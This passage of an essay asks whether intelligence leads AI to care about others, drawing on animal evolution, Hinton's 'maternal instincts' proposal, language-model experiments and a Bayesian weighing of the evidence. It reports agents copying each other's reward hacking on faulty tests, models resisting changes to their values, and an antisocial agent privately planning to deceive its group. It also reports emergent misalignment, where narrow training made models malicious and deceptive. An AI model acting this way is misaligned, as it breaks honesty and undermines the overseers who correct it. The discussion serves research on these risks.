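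Another commenter argued that developers do not need to repeat evolution, because whatever made our ancestors kind, people's brains now have mechanisms that make them kind, and researchers could study those and build something similar. Byrnes takes a similar view. He thinks evolving AIs in a shared environment and hoping they turn out nice would be a bad idea, but he wants to understand human social drives well enough to adapt them. He would not copy them exactly, because they may work properly only in someone with a human body who grows up at human speed in a family.

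This plan is the best answer to the claim that kindness is too accidental to appear in AI, because an engineer can copy the result of an accident without waiting for it to happen again. But the plan is to add concern deliberately, which implies that concern would probably not arise from intelligence or ordinary training. It also depends on a better understanding of human social drives than anyone has yet.

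As for reflection, one commenter replied that an AI that already valued altruism and approved of doing so would try to avoid changes that removed it. Soares's examples mostly concern an earlier stage, when an AI has acquired some kindness but has not yet decided whether it approves of it. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the outcome would depend on how firmly training had established that kindness before the AI began to revise itself.

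### No inherited kindness and no inherited ambition

AI's lack of an evolutionary past can also sound reassuring. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. According to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, they also argued that the pursuit of dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. A forum version of *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun as writing that "in AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

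This is close to the orthogonality thesis, although LeCun uses it to reach a hopeful conclusion. If intelligence brings no goals of its own, it brings neither a desire for power nor kindness. Chimpanzees' ambition and sympathy both came from an evolutionary history that AI does not share, so someone who expects AI to lack their ambition because it did not evolve cannot also expect it to have their sympathy because it is intelligent.

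An agent can seek power without any instinct for it, however, because power helps with almost any final goal. Cooperation can also be useful for many goals, but mainly while other agents can help or do harm. An AI's lack of evolutionary history is therefore a better reason to doubt that it will be kind than to doubt that it will seek power. The strength of its reason to seek power would still depend on whether it pursues long-term goals, which the lack of evolutionary history doesn't settle.

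### Hinton's maternal instincts

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, has proposed giving AI the kind of concern it did not inherit. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said developers should build in something like "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He expects capable AI agents to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother.

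In an interview that December, published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton described how extensively evolution had shaped maternal care. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really cares about it. He thought an AI with equally deep concern would not remove it even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers, he reasoned, would not switch off their maternal feelings to get more sleep or freedom, because they know the child would suffer. He added that if one AI mother did turn against people, others would have to restrain her.

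Hinton does not think that intelligence will produce this concern. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern of present AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not our well-being. His proposal is consistent with the orthogonality thesis because it uses animals as an example of concern that works, without assuming that intelligence will lead machines to the same concern.

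Parental care is a sensible example to follow, because it makes an animal attend to a weaker one that may never repay it. But natural selection gave babies control over their mothers over many generations, whereas people would have to design the AI that cares for them while also being the helpless party. Parental concern is also usually narrow. Lions that care for their own cubs may kill those of other lions, and an AI with maternal feelings towards its own copies would not help us.

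*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) makes the related claim that caring in general is morally neutral. Members of a drug cartel care about their operation just as aid workers care about theirs. Developers would therefore have to get right both what an AI cares about and how much it cares.

LeCun responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of an idea LeCun had promoted for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wants AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in limits. The two most important limits would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. Hinton disagrees about submission. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing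 instincts* reports that he thinks attempts to keep superhuman machines subservient will fail. But both men think someone has to build empathy in.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal feelings depend on chemistry and physiology that computers do not have. TechCentral.ie endorses his criticism and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring might not last if incentives changed. The lack of hormones rules out a direct copy of how mammals care, but something else might still do the same job, since Yoshida and Man's simulated animals fed their partners without any hormones. The worry about changing incentives is more serious, because it applies to any caring that exists only as long as training rewards it.

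Hinton may have become less confident in the proposal. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that, at a Toronto conference, he called it the best he could do so far. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code.

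### Teaching a network to bring water

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small version of the idea with the roles reversed, so that a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to look after other people. In the simulation, characters such as Anna and Béla sometimes ask for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The child can also earn a reward by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child must replace it before serving it.

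Balogh first proved that a learner whose objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person learns exactly the same behaviour if someone swaps the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Nothing in such a learner's training favours caring about the other person, however well it learns. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for two agents, in which the benefit to the partner had no effect on training until the developers added a share of it to the objective.

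A reward for caring also fails when a larger reward outweighs it. If the child counted only 1% of any reward it earned by neglecting someone, a reward of 1,000 would still count as 10, more than the 3 points of thanks it gets for bringing clean water. Balogh therefore used a veto. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by its consequences for the other person, including whether the action leaves enough time to help. It may then choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none does. When the water contains poison and two steps remain, giving it to someone scores 0, carrying on with the task scores 0.2, and replacing the water scores 1.

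After the mother had left, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a related test, where the child had to prepare a reply to someone, they completed all 270 episodes without saying anything harmful. The veto kept working no matter how large the child's own reward became.

An early problem with the mother network shows that good behaviour in training can be misleading. When Balogh trained it mainly on actions the child was already choosing, its measured error was 0.000001, but its error across all combinations of situation and action was between 13% and 27%. Training it on actions the child had not chosen removed the discrepancy, but doing this is much easier in a tiny artificial world than in the real one.

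The experiment supports the view that developers can add a lasting restraint to a system that would not have learned one. It is weaker evidence about concern for others, since the child obeys a veto that protects people without necessarily wanting their welfare for its own sake. Balogh supplied the definition of harm and prevented the child from altering the veto. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, and has no general result on whether a child free to remove the veto would keep it.

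## Whether training on human text passes on human social values

An AI system could also acquire concern for others from human writing. Language models learn from letters, novels, court judgments and online arguments written by people who already care about one another. If the models absorb human values along with human knowledge, an AI could become kind without having parents, relatives or a social group, and without anyone designing a reward for caring.

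### How values could pass through text

People express judgements in what they write, so a model that learns to predict their writing has to learn something about those judgements. Suppose an advice column prints a letter from a man who has read his sister's diary. To predict the columnist's reply, a model needs some grasp of privacy, trust and betrayal. Post-training can then strengthen some of the learned judgements, for example by rewarding considerate answers.

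There is good evidence that pretraining teaches models about human morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven models that had only been pretrained. All seven had distinct patterns for each of the five concerns in a well-known psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Post-training altered these existing patterns.

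Larger models also make moral judgements more like people's. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models a set of life-and-death dilemmas that many people had also answered. The distance between a model's answers and people's was proportional to *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>, where *S* is the model's size, so a tenfold increase in size made the distance about 21% smaller. This trend accounted for half of the variation between models.

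The effects of post-training are less predictable. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models acquire most of the values they express while learning to imitate example answers, and that standard training on people's preferences between answers changes those values little. Developers often score answers during post-training with a second network, called a reward model, which can have its own biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency", roughly getting ahead, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", or getting along with others. The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical.

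Post-training a model to be helpful can apparently weaken the concern for others it has already learned. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with models that had learned compassion for animals, then trained some to be helpful in conversation and others to write code. On English questions about animals, the coding models scored 32 percentage points higher for compassion than those trained to be helpful.

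### Heylighen's claim about language models

Heylighen, who argues that intelligence and values evolved together in animals, also thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He argues that a prompt has far too many possible answers for any computer to compare, as with the moves in his chess example. A language model instead chooses each word from those likely to come next, and which words are likely depends partly on the values of the people who wrote the training text.

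A language model given the prompt "Killing innocent people is" will probably continue with "morally wrong" or "evil", and almost never with "OK". Heylighen thinks a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would likewise never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because human writing does not make that a plausible step.

This explains well why language models' ordinary answers are usually decent, but it does not refute the orthogonality thesis. The possibility version covers every mind that could exist, and one kind of system with humanlike values does not make other kinds impossible. Heylighen also holds that language models have only "acquired preferences" and take their goals from users. If he is right, they have no final goals of their own, so they cannot be examples of intelligence leading to good final goals.

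Reproducing a judgement is also different from holding it as a goal. An atheist who has heard enough sermons can predict the next one. Similarly, a model could correctly complete the sentence about killing whether or not it has the goal of preventing killing.

Heylighen assumes that training text rarely contains plans for murder, theft or embezzlement, because authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. But people also write thrillers, war propaganda and fraudulent emails. To predict the next chapter of a thriller, a model has to work out how the murderer will avoid being caught. A model can therefore learn deceit as well as honesty from text, and a better predictor will learn both more thoroughly.

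For the same reason, a model can represent many different characters. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) describes the result of pretraining as a "mixture of personas" with no core set of values. Post-training makes one character dominant, usually a helpful assistant, but the others may still be available. Heylighen sees this variety as a strength because competing values limit one another. They can do so only while all of them are active, and a particular prompt or further training may bring out a character with much worse values.

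His argument is weakest for systems that developers train heavily by reward on tasks such as programming. Such training favours whatever earns the reward, even if no human would have written it.

### One lineage, however many models

Even if language models really do care about people, they would not be a separate origin of concern, as apes and corvids are, because they would have got their concern from us. A thousand kind language models would add nothing to the number of times kindness has evolved, just as a thousand species of bat count as one origin of wings. An AI that became kind without human text or a reward for kindness would be much stronger evidence against the orthogonality thesis, but Yoshida and Man's simulated animals rarely fed their partners until the researchers gave them a stake in their partners' welfare.

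Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of different language models become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. In biological terms, the similarity would then be closer to homology, which comes from a shared source, than to convergence, in which several intelligent minds would reach the same values independently.

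Human text could also be a common cause of intelligence and kindness in AI, much as group living could be in animals. A model that learns more from the text may become better at both solving problems and reproducing human concern for others. Intelligence and kindness would then increase together even if neither caused the other.

Training on human text can still make kind AI more likely, even though this doesn't support the claim that intelligence leads to kindness. If ten pupils of the same teacher speak French, that is good reason to expect the teacher's next pupil to speak it, but no evidence that clever people naturally come to speak French. Similarly, if models trained on human text usually turn out kind, the next one probably will too, as long as developers train it in much the same way.

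### What larger models prefer

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. Incoherent preferences contain cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of the sampled sets of three descriptions.

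Larger models also followed these preferences more often than smaller ones in open-ended answers. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they tended to name the one they had ranked highest. The largest models chose their highest-ranked option on more than 60% of such questions.

More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny having these preferences.

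These results suggest that more capable models behave more like agents with stable goals, though those goals need not be kind. They are less informative about what a model would do with real power, because choosing between two sentences had no consequences and the exchange rates come from curves the researchers fitted to many such choices. Still, few people would openly defend the relative values GPT-4o placed on different lives, so training on human text does not simply pass on the values people would endorse.

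### Do more capable models cooperate more?

Two comparisons would help separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of training. Researchers could give models of different sizes the same text and post-training, then see whether concern for others rises with capability. They could also try to train equally capable models towards opposite values. If intelligence itself produces concern for others, the larger models should be kinder in the first comparison, and it should be hard to train a capable model to be callous in the second.

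Most of the available experiments use economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, so a player who cooperates may care about the other's score or may be hoping for cooperation later.

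*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including this one. The models scored similarly on strategic skill, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play only once.

Some of Affonso's results suggest that more capable models cooperate more. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. But across successive generations of small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while in one line of Google models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Since companies also change their training from one model to the next, none of these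 comparisons isolates the effect of capability.

Nobody can punish a player for defecting in the last of ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. This is how Bostrom's AI would behave if it cooperated only as a means to calculating digits of pi. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, as one would expect if it valued cooperation for its own sake, although it may simply not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds. The most capable models in the study, including these two, played each combination of game and opponent only once, and all their opponents were simple programs.

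In experiments, language models have usually been less generous with extended reasoning than without it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran each game 100 times with four pairs of models. The table gives the results without and with extended reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the split.

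| Pair of models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested a single model, GPT-4o, in a public goods game. Four players decide whether to pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. A player who pays in 1 gets back 0.5, while the other three share 1.5. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. The training was the same in both cases, so the extra reasoning must have caused the drop.

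This counts against the idea that better reasoning automatically brings more concern, but it is a narrow test. In one example, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the model may have treated the game as an exercise in maximising its winnings. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of these famous games. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models and found that swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most such changes in presentation had no clear effect, but one score in a single game is a poor measure of a model's values.

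Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used a task that resembles the prosocial choice test for animals, because the helper lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. Their instructions were to cooperate and to maximise the group's total earnings. Among eight models, general capability did not predict how well the groups did. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

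As in the animal experiments, a low score could reflect either unwillingness to help or difficulty with the task. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by having a program make all the requests, so each model only had to decide whether to answer. o3 then scored 15% and o3-mini 17%, nearly closing the gap between them, so the original comparison does not show that the stronger model was less willing to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on the same test. When a program answered the requests instead, o3 and o3-mini both exceeded 90%, which suggests that they could do the task but often failed to share.

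None of these experiments varied capability by testing a range of model sizes with the same post-training, so intelligence could still have a modest effect. If researchers found one, it might only mean larger models copy human concern more accurately.

### Equally capable models with opposite conduct

Researchers have come closer to a direct test of whether equally capable models can have opposite values. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) made several versions of the open model Qwen3-32B by training it further on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI. The sets of documents described the same tasks, but most users in the "prosocial" set wanted to help others, while most in the "antisocial" set wanted to exploit them. All the versions had broadly similar scores on tests of ability.

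They behaved very differently. In one simulation, five agents fished a lake that held 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons, the remaining 50 grew back to 100, so the group could fish indefinitely. Groups of only the original model lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one member with the antisocial version, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and the average group survived 3.7 months.

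The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in its first month. The others took 40 tons, leaving about 37, which grew back to only 73. The antisocial agent also planned in private to mislead the others and invented excuses for breaking its promises. When the replacement was a prosocial agent, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

This is strong evidence that developers can give similarly capable models very different social behaviour. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because the documents changed what the models believed about people, and someone who expects to be cheated may act selfishly out of caution. In a separate trust game, the antisocial version sent $0.08 of its $10 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Distrust explains that result well, but it is a poor explanation for deceiving four agents that had been keeping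 to a fair share.

The prosocial version was not simply a kinder model either, since groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, fewer than one would expect from the original model. Some results also differed when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with another model, OLMo.

A useful extension would be to train models of several sizes on the same two sets of documents. If greater intelligence tends to make minds care more about others, the antisocial models should become kinder as they grow, and the gap between them and the prosocial models should shrink. Kumar and colleagues used models of about the same size, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

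Small changes to pretraining can also make a large difference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. A bad action might be hiding its real aims from its developers. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When about 1% of the text consisted of stories and articles about well-behaved AI, the figure fell to 9%.

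After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models chose badly in 34% and 9% of cases. The additional text lowered average scores on ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the result is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that learning from human text gives a model good values by default. A model's values seem to depend on what people write about AI as well as on what they write about one another.

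A model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the bad action 51% of the time after pretraining. After post-training, however, it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text.

### When a narrow lesson changes a model's whole character

A small amount of further training can also turn a well-behaved model into a broadly harmful one, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the first demonstration, from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for, and the models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

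*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of flawed code gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Most of this effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a computer security course. The model therefore seems to have learned both how to write flawed code and something about the character of someone who would secretly supply it.

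The same paper found that this character was present before the extra training, as a pattern in the model's internal activity. Removing the pattern throughout training reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never seen the flawed code raised them to as much as 45.4%. This supports the view that pretraining produces many characters, including bad ones, and later training can bring out one of them.

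Greater capability has not clearly protected models from the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports harmful answers roughly 20% of the time for GPT-4o and about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating. It also mentions the objection that training a model only on narrow examples is unrealistic and that developers would normally mix in harmless ones.

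Emergent misalignment shows that a model's character can change worryingly easily, but it also weakens an argument against expecting AI to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that a large network could learn thousands of separate ways of seeming friendly, with no general concern behind them. In emergent misalignment experiments, gradient descent produced a broad change of character even though a narrow habit would have met the training objective. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites research that found the broad change easier for a model to learn. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, teaching a model to be considerate in some situations could make it considerate in many others. How long that would last under further training is a separate question.

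### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models may also learn from human text to do what others around them do. This could spread kindness through a group, but it can also spread misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents were given programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The agents were told to report any task they could not complete and were forbidden to write code merely to pass the test.

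When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every example of cheating, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

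Vaid compares this to people who break a rule more readily after seeing others break it and get away with it. But the teammate's work also showed the agents how to pass the test, so some may have copied a useful method without treating it as permission to break the rule. The change also did not always last. When agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

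Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Cheating on a task doesn't measure concern for others, but differences this large make it unwise to predict a model's behavior from the fact that it learned from human text.

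## Working out how far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Nobody has measured the numbers needed to apply it to the argument from animals, so the ones below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. They are useful mainly for finding which assumptions make the argument strong or weak.

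### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

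*new odds* = *likelihood ratio* × *old odds*

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, give the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. Suppose 70% of people with the disease have certain eye problems, compared with 7% of everyone else. The eye problems are then strong evidence of the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but they raise its probability only to about 1 in 1,500.

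Evidence can also fit a hypothesis and yet count against it. In another of their examples, investigators find blood from two people at a crime scene. One trace is type O, which 60% of local people have, and the other is type AB, which 1% have. Oliver, a suspect, has type O. If he left one of the traces, the chance that the other person had type AB is 0.01. If two strangers left them, the chance of finding one trace of each type is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 0.83, so the blood is weak evidence that Oliver was not there, even though one trace matches his type.

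### Five kind lineages and a solitary one

Hypothesis A is that intelligence itself tends to produce concern for others. Hypothesis B is that an animal's way of life, such as caring for young or depending on a group, produces this concern, and that intelligence adds nothing. Suppose for now that one of these is true, and that someone initially gives A a 20% probability.

This person learns of five intelligent lineages that separately evolved concern for others. They estimate that an intelligent lineage would have a 0.9 chance of showing concern under A and a 0.2 chance under B, so each lineage has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying the five ratios gives 4.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 1,845, which raises the odds of A from 0.25 to about 461 and the person's belief in A to above 99%.

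The mistake is the figure of 0.2, which is too low for these five lineages because they all live in groups. It might be reasonable for a lineage picked at random from the whole animal kingdom. If B is true, group life tends to produce concern, so the probability of finding concern in such animals is perhaps 0.8. The ratio for each lineage then falls to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the five ratios multiply to only about 1.8. The odds rise to 0.45, and belief in A rises from 20% to about 31%.

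The next piece of evidence is an intelligent, solitary lineage that shows no concern for others, as octopuses appear to be. The probability of finding one is 0.3 if A is true and 0.9 if B is true. The ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 0.15 and belief in A to about 13%. The evidence as a whole has made A less likely than it was at the start.

By these figures, finding concern in an intelligent, solitary lineage would be more informative than finding it in more group-living ones. It would take 12 group-living lineages like the first five, rather than only five, to raise belief in A from 20% to about 50%. An intelligent, solitary lineage would have a 0.7 probability of showing concern under A and 0.1 under B. That is a ratio of 7, so finding concern in one such lineage would be enough to raise belief in A from 20% to 64%.

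Orangutans are a doubtful example of such a lineage. They are clever and fairly solitary, and they handed tools to partners in distress, but they could have inherited the tendency to help from an ancestor they share with other apes. Orangutan mothers also look after their young for years, so B would predict indifference much less confidently.

### Changing the inputs

The table shows how belief in A changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

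| Assumption | After five social lineages | After adding the solitary lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 31% | 13% |
| Two separate origins instead of five | 24% | 10% |
| Unreliable tests of concern | 27% | 14% |
| Little research on the solitary lineage | 31% | 25% |
| Under B, intelligence amplifies concern | 20% | 8% |
| Under B, social lineages show concern with probability 0.6 | 65% | 39% |
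| Starting belief of 50% | 64% | 38% |

Reducing the number of origins makes little difference here because each social lineage was only slightly more likely under A. With the naive ratio of 4.5, reducing the number to two origins would have lowered the belief from more than 99% to about 84%.

The row for unreliable tests assumes that a test detects concern 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 30% of the time when it is absent. A positive result has a probability of 0.84 under A and 0.78 under B, so the ratio falls from 1.125 to about 1.08. Such doubts are reasonable even about the best comparison of primates. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species in that comparison had only one group each, and considers whether testing more groups would have changed the result. However, unreliable tests also weaken the evidence from the solitary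 lineage, so the final figure hardly changes.

Lack of research on octopuses matters more. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody would have reported concern in octopuses even if they showed it. The absence of reports then has a probability of 0.72 under A and 0.96 under B. The ratio is 0.75 instead of one third, and belief in A ends at 25%, slightly above where it began. The case against A from octopuses therefore depends heavily on how well researchers have looked.

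B as first stated is also too simple, because intelligence may strengthen concern that an animal's way of life has already produced. A version of B that includes this effect could give concern in clever, social animals a probability of 0.9, the same as A does. The five lineages would then have a ratio of 1 and give no reason to prefer A. If someone starts with 20% belief in A, 40% in the original B and 40% in the version where intelligence amplifies concern, those figures become about 10%, 32% and 58% after all six lineages. Amplification does best because it fits both the kind social animals and the indifferent solitary one, but it would not produce concern in a mind that had none.

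The starting belief matters too, and people disagree about it. Someone who finds Heylighen's case against the orthogonality thesis convincing might well start at 50%.

The animal calculation depends most on how strongly B predicts concern in intelligent, group-living animals. Raising that number from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered belief in A from more than 99% to 31%. The primate experiments suggest that 0.8 is too high if concern means giving food without being asked. Burkart and colleagues report that in the last two test sessions, two group-living species, lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs, never fed a companion, and a third, Japanese macaques, did so only seven times in 140 trials.

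But this does not necessarily help A, because capuchins, which are among the cleverest monkeys, also gave very little, so A's figure of 0.9 looks too high as well. How far the evidence should move a belief depends on the ratio between the two predictions. The primate data give no sign that intelligence raises that ratio much above 1, since species with larger brains gave slightly less.

### From animals to AI

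Confidence in A is not enough for confidence that intelligence will make AI care about people, because the tendency would also have to hold in systems trained by gradient descent, and the resulting concern would have to extend to humans. The probability that all of this is true is the probability of A, multiplied by the chance that the tendency carries over to those systems, and then by the chance that the concern extends to humans if the tendency does carry over.

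If these chances are 0.3 and 0.5, a 13% belief in A becomes 0.13 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 2%. The 31% belief becomes about 5%, and even the belief of more than 99% from the naive count becomes only about 15%. A person could therefore accept every step of the argument about animals and still doubt that it applied to AI.

Because natural selection and gradient descent differ, empathy and cooperation in animals should change our beliefs about AI much less than they would if the two processes were alike. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that the animals of one generation together go through billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die. We therefore need separate evidence before expecting a pattern that evolution produced to appear in AI.

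Experiments on language models provide little of that support. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The instructions did not tell the models what to aim for.

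Four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed 5.4 and 9.2. If A were true and reasoning were a fair measure of intelligence, we would expect the opposite. But the models also differed in their training. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of a single model, o3-mini, from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but the share of players contributing five tokens or fewer also rose, from 7% to 30%. More reasoning seems to have made its behaviour more extreme, but not consistently more generous.

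Other results are similarly mixed. Li and Shirado found that extra reasoning made GPT-4o less cooperative, while Affonso suggests that larger models may cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Results that point both ways have a combined likelihood ratio fairly close to 1, so they should not raise the 0.3 by much.

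The final figure of 2% is the chance that intelligence itself would lead an AI to care about people. The chance that an AI will care about people for any reason could be higher, because it might also acquire that concern from human writing or deliberate training. Someone could be hopeful about either of these while giving A almost no weight.

### Why the possibility claim does not move

Evidence for A counts against the no-correlation version of the orthogonality thesis but not against the possibility version. Someone could raise their confidence in A from 20% to 99% without becoming less confident that intelligent minds without concern for others are possible.

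Natural selection would almost certainly not produce an animal that wants only to make paperclips, even if such a mind were possible, because the animal would neglect food and mates and leave no descendants. We should therefore expect to see the same animals whether or not such a mind could exist, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing them should not change our belief about whether it could.

### Common errors in weighing the evidence

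A common error is to count related species as separate origins. In the corrected calculation, treating ten related species as ten origins would raise belief in A from 20% to 45%. If there were really only two origins, belief should rise only to 24%.

Statistical tests can make the same mistake. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, discuss milk and the small middle-ear bones that distinguish mammals. Both appeared once, on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, but a standard test finds a strong link between them. Let *t* be the length of that branch and *T* the total length of all the branches in the tree. If the two traits always evolve together, the chance that they appeared on that branch is *t*/*T*. If they are unrelated, it is (*t*/*T*)<sup>2</sup>. The likelihood ratio in favour of a link is therefore

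(*t*/*T*) / (*t*/*T*)<sup>2</sup> = *T*/*t*

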